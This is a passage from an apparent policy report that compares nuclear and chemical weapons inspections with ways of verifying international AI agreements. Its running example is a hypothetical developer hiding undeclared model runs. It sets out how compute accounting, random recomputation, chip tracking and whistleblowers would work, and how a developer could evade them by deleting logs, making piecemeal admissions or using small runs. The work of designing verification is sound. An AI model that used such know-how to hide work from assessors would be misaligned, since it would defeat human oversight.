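A developer could falsify its training logs because it writes them itself, whereas North Korea could not choose the isotopes in its waste. The closest equivalent to a waste sample would be the checkpoint log and the saved checkpoints. An assessor could repeat a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether the result was close to the next, which would make a log harder to fake. But Larkfield could delete an undeclared run's logs and checkpoints in minutes, leaving the assessor nothing to compare. Electricity meter records would still include the run's consumption, but they would not show whether the electricity was used for training or other work.

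A distilled model might be evidence of an undeclared parent. If a declared Alder assistant repeated peculiar errors that no other known model makes, an assessor might suspect that Larkfield had trained it on an unlisted model's answers. This would be weaker evidence than an isotope ratio, because models can also pick up habits from public text. Even if the suspicion were correct, the assessor, like the IAEA in 1993, would have good reason to think that something was missing, but would not know how powerful the missing model was.

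### South Africa opens its records

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and sent its initial report that autumn. It had produced highly enriched uranium for more than a decade at a plant near Pretoria that no inspector had visited. The IAEA's member states asked Hans Blix, the agency's director general, to check that the report was complete. The government let inspectors visit sites the report did not list and gave them the plant's old operating records.

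An enrichment plant splits natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, into a small enriched product and a large quantity of depleted "tails". No uranium-235 disappears, apart from small losses, so inspectors can estimate what a plant produced from what went in:

product = feed × (0.711 − *t*) / (*p* − *t*)

where *p* is the percentage of uranium-235 in the product and *t* the percentage in the tails. With invented figures, 100 tonnes of feed, a 90 per cent product and tails at 0.30 per cent give about 458 kg. If the tails are really at 0.25 per cent, the plant made about 514 kg. The difference of 55 kg contains about 50 kg of uranium-235, enough for two bombs by the IAEA's yardstick. An error of a twentieth of a percentage point in the tails could therefore hide two weapons.

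Inspectors found an apparent discrepancy in South Africa's nuclear material balance. They reviewed the operating records and checked the stored material, and in 1993 the IAEA concluded that the plant could reasonably have produced the amounts South Africa had declared. This fell short of proof because nobody could go back and measure every kilogram that had passed through the plant.

On 24 March 1993, while the check was under way, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The initial report had included the uranium from the bombs without mentioning that it had been used in them. The agreement deals with material and did not require South Africa to disclose this. Inspectors then examined the weapons programme's records to see whether all its uranium had been returned. The programme had destroyed much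 of its design paperwork, but its uranium accounts had survived.

South Africa had decided to give up its bombs and wanted other countries to believe it, so it gained from every record it could produce. An AI developer in the same position could offer an assessor years of job schedules, chip records and purchase invoices, as long as it had kept them. Small uncertainties would matter here too, because Larkfield's 50,000 chips could do about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If the records left a tenth of that in doubt, the unexplained compute would be twice the amount used in the run that produced Alder-0. Assessors would have to ask for logs before anyone had a reason to destroy them, so a rule on keeping records should take effect well before any rule on declaring models.

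### The Additional Protocol

Even before Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered, the IAEA could ask to see undeclared sites, but its dispute with North Korea showed how slow and confrontational that was. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which routinely gives inspectors more information and easier access. Each country has to sign a protocol separately, and about 140 have brought one into force.

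| | Safeguards agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the country reports | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Also uranium mines, related research without nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, and exports of listed equipment |
| Where inspectors go | Mostly agreed points in declared facilities | Also anywhere on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours during an inspection |
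| Undeclared places | A special inspection, which the country can dispute | Also access to take environmental samples at a location the IAEA specifies |

*Environmental sampling* usually means wiping surfaces with cloth and testing the dust in a laboratory that can identify single particles of uranium. Inspectors could already do this in places they visited under the old agreements. The Protocol extended it to places a country had never listed.

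The wider reports help mainly because they overlap. If one country reports selling special pipes for an enrichment plant and the buyer reports no such plant, the IAEA can ask about the mismatch. An AI agreement could similarly require chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers to report separately from developers. Birch's 50,000 chips would appear in a seller's report even if Larkfield left them out of its own.

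The Protocol also added to a dispute over what the older agreements allow. INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA the right and duty to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, which the IAEA reads as including undeclared material. Critics, including some international lawyers, note that the same sentence says "in accordance with the terms" of the agreement, and most of those terms concern declared material. They conclude that the IAEA needs a Protocol before it can look for anything undeclared, and argue that the Protocol would otherwise have been unnecessary.

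North Korea's agreement supports both sides. Article 71 lets inspectors verify "the information contained in the initial report" but does not mention information that the report omits. Article 73 allows special inspections if the information available is not adequate for the IAEA "to fulfil its responsibilities", so its reach depends on what those responsibilities are. In its account of its work in 1992, the IAEA distinguished between correctness and completeness, writing that inspectors were to "verify the correctness" of the report and "assess its completeness".

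The Board sided with the IAEA's reading when it endorsed the special inspection in 1993, and again in 1995, when it agreed that safeguards should cover completeness as well as correctness. The IAEA's interpretation is therefore the stronger one in practice, but for most countries without a Protocol, its annual conclusions still say only that *declared* material stayed in peaceful use. It extends the conclusion to all nuclear material only where a country has a Protocol and the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared activity. One sentence in an AI agreement giving the assessor authority to look for undeclared models could avoid decades of argument.

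### Iran and the dust that stayed

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it. In 2018 Israel took a large archive of Iranian nuclear papers from a warehouse in Tehran and publicly named another site, Turquzabad, as a secret store. IAEA inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in 2019 and found uranium particles. In the following years they investigated three more undeclared sites at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan.

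In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). It said that Iran then kept material or contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) describes this as the first time the IAEA had said that the four sites were directly connected. In a reply that the IAEA circulated, Iran blamed the uranium particles that inspectors had found on sabotage or another malicious act. It also said, correctly at the time, that its declared uranium, including its stock enriched to 60 per cent, was fully under IAEA monitoring, but this did not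 address the four sites.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The finding concerned Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities, wording repeated in a later Board resolution (IAEA, 2026). The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. The process was slower than in North Korea's case. Six years passed between the samples at Turquzabad and the finding, and the Board had passed five resolutions since 2020 demanding that Iran act.

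Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran has since kept them away from the bombed sites. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's standard if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but nobody outside Iran has been able to confirm where the rest is. The material that worries inspectors most in 2026 is this stock, which Iran had declared and they had verified for years.

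Inspectors can learn little from a declaration they cannot check, as an enrichment plant at Isfahan shows. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started, and they have never seen it. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the plant's exact location remains unconfirmed, although diplomats suspect that it is in the tunnels under Isfahan.

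Diplomacy has not restored access. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement that November. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and Iran refused a request to visit. A second war began on 28 February. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published a Persian version of the IAEA's report of 13 November, gives this chronology. In June the Board said, as it had about North Korea, that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. In September it reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against.

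At the IAEA Board's November meeting, director general Rafael Grossi said the only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that Grossi has proposed returning in small steps and that the IAEA acknowledged the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). He said Iran had built its underground sites because of the threat of attack.

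Iran had declared the main enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed. Other governments will have noticed, and a list of computing sites would be just as useful to anyone planning sabotage or the theft of model weights. Any AI assessor would have to promise to protect its lists strictly, and some governments would not believe the promise.

Stolen documents and uranium particles revealed Iran's undeclared sites, in some cases many years after work there had stopped. AI training leaves documents, emails and people who remember it, but no physical trace comparable to uranium particles. Once a developer has deleted every copy of a model, an inspector would find only ordinary computers. An assessor would also lose track much faster than the IAEA has in Iran. Iran's known stock of enriched uranium cannot grow without a working plant, whereas 50,000 chips left unwatched for a year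 and a half could train nine models the size of Birch-0.

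## What did Syria leave out of its chemical weapons declaration?

Chemical weapons leave traces, as uranium does, and since 2014 inspectors have used those traces to correct Syria's declaration. In September 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons and requires members to declare and destroy any they have. A month earlier, a sarin attack had killed more than 1,300 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied using chemical weapons and joined the convention to avert air strikes (Associated Press, 2026).

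### The declared arsenal

Syria prepared its declaration with help from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, and submitted it on 23 October 2013. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and a total of 27 production facilities. Syria said it could not destroy the chemicals itself, so other countries provided ships and ports to take them abroad. The last shipment left on 22 June 2014, eight days before the deadline for destroying the chemicals. According to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), inspectors had verified the destruction of all the declared chemical weapons by January 2016 and of all 27 facilities by July 2018.

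On 4 April 2017, fifteen months after inspectors accounted for the last of the declared chemicals, a sarin attack hit the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. In 2018 the convention's members concluded that Syria's use of chemical weapons proved "by direct implication" that it had failed to declare and destroy all of them.

Later chemical attacks are stronger evidence that Syria had undeclared weapons in 2017 than that its 2013 declaration was incomplete, because the government could have declared everything truthfully and then made more. Most of the attacks that OPCW investigators confirmed also involved chlorine, which has ordinary uses such as treating water. Members do not have to declare chlorine as a weapon unless they intend to use it as one. Research exemptions for AI models raise the same difficulty of judging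 intent. Inspectors therefore had to check the original declaration itself to learn whether it was incomplete.

### The Declaration Assessment Team

Several member states doubted the declaration within six months. In April 2014, while ships were still collecting the chemicals, the OPCW's director-general set up the Declaration Assessment Team to check whether the declaration was accurate and complete.

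With production records, the team could have compared what Syria had produced with what it had used, lost or handed over, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. But Syria said that many of the original documents did not exist or that it could not obtain them. Without them, the team could not easily tell whether a missing tonne of mustard gas had been used up in tests or was still in an undeclared bunker.

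The team therefore relied on interviews and physical samples. The OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* lists more than 150 technical meetings, 70 interviews, 40 site visits and 160 samples over 25 trips. Syria supplied a little over 100 related documents for a programme that had lasted more than four decades. Syrian officials also witnessed all the team's work, including the interviews, and received copies of the recordings, so an engineer who contradicted the official account would have done so in front of his own government.

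Syria declared that one of its production facilities had never made weapons. The OPCW team's evidence, including samples, indicated that the site had been used to produce nerve agents or load them into weapons, according to UN Geneva's *‘Limited’ progress in closing Syria chemical weapons file* (2021). The OPCW asked Syria for the types and quantities. Syria offered explanations for the nerve agent at the site, but the OPCW stood by its finding. *Syrian Chemicals Stockpile Declaration Still Incomplete* (Masterson, 2021) reported that the team's samples also contained indicators of three undeclared agents.

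Syria listed the facility but probably left any nerve agent made there out of its declared stock. Its declaration was therefore probably incomplete as well as incorrect. An AI assessor could face the same problem if Larkfield listed Birch-0 but described it as a failed experiment that nobody had trained further.

### Seventeen amendments

By September 2023 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times. It had added a production facility and four research sites, and had admitted researching five more chemical agents. It had also declared or otherwise acknowledged several thousand munitions. The OPCW attributed these amendments to its own staff's work.

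A government that amends its declaration in this way admits roughly what inspectors have already found. When inspectors find a trace or a contradiction and ask about it, the government offers an innocent explanation, and if that fails, it declares enough to account for the evidence. The inspectors then have to find something else before they can ask again.

Suppose Larkfield has declared only its Alder models, and an Alder assistant's peculiar errors make the assessor suspect that it has an undeclared parent model. Larkfield admits that it trained the assistant partly on Birch-0, and declares Birch-0, which scores 35. Months later a former employee mentions a research assistant that the engineers use, so Larkfield declares Birch-1. It still has not declared the defence ministry's Birch-2. Every entry Larkfield has added is accurate, and an official who counted the amendments might take them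 as a sign of good faith.

Larkfield would have little reason to be more forthcoming if a late admission cost it nothing. Suppose it left ten models off its list and the assessor had a 30 per cent chance of finding each one, independently. On average Larkfield would have to admit to three and could keep seven. But the chance that the assessor would find at least one is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The assessor would almost certainly learn that the list was incomplete, but not most of what was missing. It should therefore treat the first omission it finds as a reason to re-examine the whole declaration, including entries it had already accepted. Honest parties will also need to correct mistakes, and a fixed period for penalty-free corrections could help them. However, it matters whether a party volunteers a correction or makes it only after someone asks.

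The OPCW had 19 outstanding issues with Syria's declaration in March 2021 and 19 in May 2026, because further work produced new issues as old ones were settled. By September 2023 the OPCW had raised 24 issues in total and settled four, leaving 20 open. By May 2026 it had raised 26 and settled seven. Some issues needed only a missing form, while others concerned hundreds of tonnes of chemicals.

### Visas and voting rights

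In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, disclose the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, and resolve all outstanding issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation, a penalty no member had received before.

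The Declaration Assessment Team had completed its 24th round of consultations that February. From April, Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert and made financial and other demands. In October Syria said it was ready for another round but still refused the visa, so the OPCW did not send the team, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Declaration of Compliance Still Not in Accordance with Chemical Weapons Convention*. Smaller groups visited in 2023 but could not hold technical consultations. The 25th round took place from 30 October to 5 November 2023, more than two and a half years after the 24th, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*.

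Syria held up the OPCW's work for more than two years by refusing to admit one person, even though the OPCW had very wide rights there. In 2013 its Executive Council authorised it to inspect any site that a member state linked to the chemical weapons programme, unless the director-general thought a visit unwarranted, and the Security Council required Syria to give inspectors unfettered access. An AI agreement should let the assessor choose its own staff, and should treat a refused visa as a refused inspection.

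The suspension may have made cooperation worse, since the visa refusals began in the same month. It was also a mild penalty compared with the risk of telling the truth, because Syria could manage without its vote at the OPCW, while a full declaration would have supplied evidence for prosecutions over chemical attacks. A developer facing a halt to its most valuable model lineage would make a similar comparison.

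### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. They gave the OPCW visas, security escorts and free access to sites and people, according to the United Nations' *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. But they told the OPCW they did not know which parts of the programme Assad's government had left undeclared. The OPCW therefore expected Syria to declare items as people discovered them, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025). Syria was still amending its declaration bit by bit, but now because the government lacked information.

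Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in its chemical weapons programme. By late May 2026, OPCW staff had visited more than 20 of these and concluded that at least four might have to be declared, according to *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026). At that rate, visiting the other 80 or so would take four to five years. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

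By the time inspectors visited locations near Aleppo in January 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders that Syria had reported at one of them had disappeared. The Syrian army opened an investigation. The OPCW withdrew its staff in March because of fighting in the region, and they resumed work in the spring.

In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several locations, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's representative to the OPCW, Mohammad Katoub, told Reuters that they had found more than 70 rockets and bombs, raw ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine, a stabiliser (reproduced in Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects*, 2026). The bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets were the type that hit Ghouta in 2013, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of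 Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical for making nerve agents, empty munitions, and two sites where it was storing the items found. In August, inspectors checked that the stored items matched the new entries and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to the UN disarmament chief's account in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a September Security Council meeting. The bombs were "category three" weapons, a class that covers unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemical weapons, according to ThePrint.

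On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights, which the Associated Press called a reward for "constructive engagement" in *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Under the 2021 decision, Syria was supposed to regain its rights only after completing all three tasks from 2020, and in late May the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none of them. The members had loosened that condition in November 2025 by letting the Council take progress into account. This was sensible, because the original rule treated a government that could not complete its declaration the same as one that refused to, and a government that did not know what its predecessor had hidden could have stayed suspended for years.

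On 24 November 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the convention's members that the August work was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. She also said that in early November her staff had identified what they believed was equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, as Ibrahim (2026) reported for Syria's state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. Arab News reported in *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* that a Syrian delegation in The Hague called for a joint timetable to finish the inspections and end the exceptional measures against Syria.

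A budget shortfall may now slow the search. The OPCW was short of a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Dallafior told staff that operations, including trips to Syria, would pause in December, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). An AI assessor would be more vulnerable to missed payments, because its largest contributors would probably include the countries whose models it most needed to examine.

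### Comparing the finds with the suspicions

The Declaration Assessment Team had suspected that Syria still had undeclared munitions, agents and facilities. Russia had long accused the OPCW of pursuing the matter for political reasons, and told the Security Council in September 2026 that the outstanding issues could have been settled much earlier if the OPCW had acted in good faith. The May finds are strong evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they do not yet account for the quantities involved.

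| What the OPCW suspected or could not account for under Assad | What had emerged by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Several thousand large munitions | More than 70 bombs and rockets, of which inspectors have seen 42 destroyed |
| Several hundred tonnes of agents and ingredients | Ingredients for nerve agents and traces in barrels; no tonnage announced |
| Undeclared facilities | One more production facility declared; at least four other places under examination |
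| Nerve agent work at a supposedly unused facility | No settlement announced |

The munitions in the table are at most a few per cent of the missing total. The OPCW believed that at least 360 tonnes of mustard gas and five tonnes of sarin ingredients had disappeared during the first disarmament effort, according to Semafor's *US funding freeze impacts Syrian chemical weapons clean-up*. Syria admitted under questioning that it had used large quantities of ingredients and munitions in tests, which may account for some of the missing material. Some may also have been used in attacks, and some may still be buried. *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (Sampson, 2026) reported that OPCW investigators thought the full extent of the programme might remain unknown.

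The team had been right that the declaration was incomplete, but after ten years it still could not say what was missing. It had far more material to examine after the government fell. Syria's foreign minister said in October 2026 that his government had handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. That figure is his government's own count. Assad's officials had supplied only a little over 100 documents. The minister also said that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed some records.

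### Libya's second declaration

Libya's declaration was also incomplete, though the case was smaller. Muammar Gaddafi's government renounced chemical weapons in December 2003, joined the convention early the next year and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas. Many governments held Libya up as a model of voluntary disarmament. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities declared more mustard gas and several hundred artillery shells containing it, which inspectors confirmed in January 2012. The extra gas was a small fraction of the original stock, so most of the 2004 declaration had been accurate.

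In both Libya and Syria, the fuller account came from people who had no reason to protect the old government. A developer's new owners might open its records, but they would have bought the undeclared models too and might prefer to keep them. The two cases may also mislead us about how often declarations are incomplete. Outsiders learned what was missing because the governments fell, and nobody knows how many surviving governments have left something out.

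### The inspection that no state has requested

Under the convention, any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in that member's territory. The inspected country has no right to refuse. It receives at least 12 hours' notice of the location before the inspectors land, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of landing. The country therefore has about five days to prepare, but within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. It can also limit what the inspectors see through managed access, for example by covering equipment or putting papers away.

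An inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of the Council's 41 members, or at least 31.

In nearly thirty years no country is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States has repeatedly accused Russia and Iran of incomplete declarations without requesting an inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the accused country can respond by demanding a visit to one of the accuser's sites. To choose the right building, the accuser may also have to reveal what its spies have learned. The convention lets members ask each other for explanations first, which is easier and less hostile. The special arrangements made for Syria in 2013 already provided for inspections of any site that a member named.

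A request can also backfire. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a rival has hidden weapons at a site, and that inspectors would find any weapons there half the time. The chance that they find nothing is 60 per cent. If they do find nothing, the chance that the rival is hiding weapons there is still

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

The accuser would still have good reason to be suspicious, but the rival could announce that inspectors had cleared it. Officials who expect this will probably keep their suspicions to themselves.

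Supporters of the rule can argue that the possibility of a challenge inspection deters cheating. Outsiders cannot easily test this, because the right to request one would go unused whether it deterred all cheating or nobody expected it to be used. Syria's omissions suggest that it did not deter everyone. Each year without a request also makes the first one more dramatic, and the government that received it could easily call it a provocation.

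An AI agreement that copied the rule would probably meet the same reluctance. Only a few governments would have the intelligence to suspect a hidden model like Birch, and most of those would not want a rival's experts to examine their own models in return. The OPCW's staff cannot start a challenge inspection themselves, whereas the IAEA has demanded special inspections in North Korea. An AI assessor could be given that power, along with a fixed number of short-notice visits each year, some of them chosen at random so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

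The OPCW randomly selects some of the commercial chemical plants it inspects, but only from those that members have declared. An AI assessor that selected computing sites at random would have to draw them from a list it had compiled itself.

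## Could assessors find training runs that nobody declared?

An assessor that compiles its own list of sites has to find out what each site is doing and whether any are missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divides this task into three questions: whether declared uses of computing are as described, whether known sites also do undeclared work, and whether any large sites are unknown. For Larkfield, this means checking that the Alder runs happened as logged, that the Alder building was used for nothing else, and that there is no Birch building.

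Baker and colleagues judge a whole system by its weakest part, because good results on one of these checks do not make up for poor results on another. Suppose an assessor would notice a falsely described job 90 per cent of the time, undeclared work at a known site 80 per cent of the time, and an unknown site 20 per cent of the time. A government that wanted to hide a run would presumably use an unknown site, so the assessor's chance of finding it would be 20 per cent, and better checks on declared jobs would not change that.

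The paper considers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months, because tracking anything smaller could mean monitoring ordinary businesses and even home computers. Birch-0, which used 50,000 chips for 60 days, is large enough. Birch-2's run would have used 5,000 chips for only about a month, and the distilled student model described earlier needed about 1,000 chips for 52 days. A party could therefore pass every check in the paper while leaving out a model that scores 75.

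### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three that use equipment and three that depend on people. Each layer could in theory answer all of these questions.

| Layer | What an assessor could learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data each chip used | Work on chips without reliable features |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips or servers exchange | Exchanges the taps do not reach |
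| Power meters and other sensors | When the chips work, and how hard | Jobs smaller than the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever staff know and choose to report | Work that only a few loyal people know about |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts and the declaration | Staff who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Possibly any site, without its owner's consent | Nobody outside the agency can easily say |

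One chip feature, secure boot, allows a chip to start only with approved basic software, which then signs a record of the code, data and results of every job. That record would give assessors the most direct view of what a chip did. Taps and sensors sit outside the chips, so engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but assessors would have to infer the work from its traffic or electricity use.

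This equipment helps only at sites where someone has installed it. For unknown sites, Baker and colleagues add records that track each chip from factory to scrapyard, or chips that stop working unless someone renews their permit. Whoever controlled the permits could switch off another country's computers, so the paper discusses requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Do the declared jobs fill the site?

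Compute accounting, which compares a site's capacity with its declared work, is the main test for undeclared runs at known sites. Suppose the assessor knows about the Birch building and wants to account for 90 days there. With 50,000 chips, the site has

50,000 × 90 × 24 = 108 million chip-hours

Electricity meters on the servers indicate that the chips were busy for 90 per cent of that time, or 97.2 million chip-hours. Larkfield declares one training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of answering customers' questions. The assessor converts this work into time:

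chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful operations. If Larkfield's chips peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that, each does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. The declared 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP then accounts for 76.4 million chip-hours and leaves 20.8 million unexplained. Those hours are enough for 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the run that produced Alder-0.

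But the assessor had to estimate the 40 per cent. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the quality of the software. If Larkfield achieved 31 per cent, the declared jobs would explain almost all the busy time. The assessor's choice between a hidden large run and inefficient software would therefore depend on a difference of nine percentage points.

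Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that declared jobs ran efficiently, since a generous allowance for waste would also leave room for undeclared work. Honest developers with slow software would then fail the check, so the assessor might have to help them improve their software. The assessor could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw. That estimate would have errors too, because the energy a chip needs per operation depends on the job, the cooling and the age of the hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. An error of 1.5 per cent over a year at the Birch site would be about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice what Larkfield used for Birch-2.

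### Recomputing a random sample

Compute accounting assumes that the declared jobs really took place. To test that, the assessor needs a log that divides all of the site's chip time into blocks, with the code, inputs and results for each. It picks blocks at random, repeats the work on computers it controls, and compares the results. If undeclared work fills a share *p* of the blocks and the assessor makes *n* checks, the chance of drawing at least one bad block is

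1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With undeclared work in 1 per cent of blocks, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

| Where the undeclared work is | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1% of logged blocks | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| In 0.1% of logged blocks | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| At a site outside the log | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of bad blocks and barely on the size of the site, so sampling suits very large data centres. One per cent of a year's work at the Birch site is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little more than Larkfield used for Birch-2.

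The amount of computation needed for the checks depends on how finely the log divides the work into blocks. If a block is one hour on an eight-chip server, 300 checks take 2,400 chip-hours, which a single server could do in under two weeks. If a block is one hour of a run that uses all 50,000 chips, the same 300 checks take 15 million chip-hours, more than 3 per cent of the site's annual capacity. An agreement would therefore need to specify small blocks, and researchers would need to find ways to check one server's part of a large run separately.

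The 95 per cent figure also assumes that the assessor always recognises a bad block. If it recognised only half of them, the figure would fall to 78 per cent. False alarms are also possible, because two honest runs of the same program often give slightly different results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total. If one honest block in a thousand failed to match, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26 per cent of the time, so the assessor would need a way to recheck before accusing anyone.

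Baker and colleagues list six causes of such mismatches when a finished model answers questions, and give a remedy for each, such as whole-number arithmetic. Repeating a stretch of a model's training is harder than repeating its answers. Researchers have tested the methods in only a few experiments, and nobody can prove that the methods would catch every false record.

### Finding a site that is missing from the log

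The zeros in the table's last row come from sampling a list that the developer wrote. An assessor can do better by sampling somebody else's list. Suppose chip makers' records show that they delivered a million advanced chips to Larkfield's country, of which Birch's 50,000 are 5 per cent. The assessor draws serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip. With 59 draws, the chance of choosing at least one Birch chip is

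1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

The assessor does not need to know that the Birch building exists, because Larkfield has to show the chip, and thus the building, or explain why it cannot.

A missing chip is weaker evidence than a bad block because the owner may have scrapped or resold the chip, and its absence doesn't show what it computed. The method also needs complete factory records. Baker and colleagues expect chips sold before an agreement to be a particular problem, although assessors could trace many of them later. A country that makes its own chips would have to let inspectors into its factories.

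*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Governments could use five without the suspected country's permission: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections, which need access to data centres, chip factories or developers. Two need special hardware that makes chips report their location or any unauthorised use.

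Remote sensing and energy monitoring are useful because a large site uses so much power. If each Birch chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site draws 70 megawatts, nearly as much as 60,000 average American homes. Almost all of that leaves the building as heat, which infrared cameras on satellites may detect. The IAEA already uses satellite pictures to check what countries report and to plan its visits. Customs officials could also notice a country importing far more chips than its declared sites need.

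Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. Satellite and power data would mainly help an assessor decide which sites to visit.

### People who know about a run

Developing a large model takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted those credited in the developers' technical papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These figures leave out many others who would know about a secret site, including builders, electricians, security guards, suppliers and accountants.

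The formula for random checks also works for potential whistleblowers. If 300 people know about an undeclared run and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will. With 30 people the chance is 26 per cent. People do not decide independently, though, because colleagues share the same loyalties and fears, and one arrest may silence all of them.

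Rewards and protection could make each person more likely to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues cite Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million in 2016 to settle charges that it had misused customers' money. Three people whose information led to that settlement shared $83 million in 2018. An international programme would also have to protect people from their own governments. Baker and colleagues propose that staff regularly visit an office that the assessor controls, and that every visit take the same amount of time so that nobody stands out. Staff could check the parts of the declaration about their own work against what they know, without handing over any code or weights.

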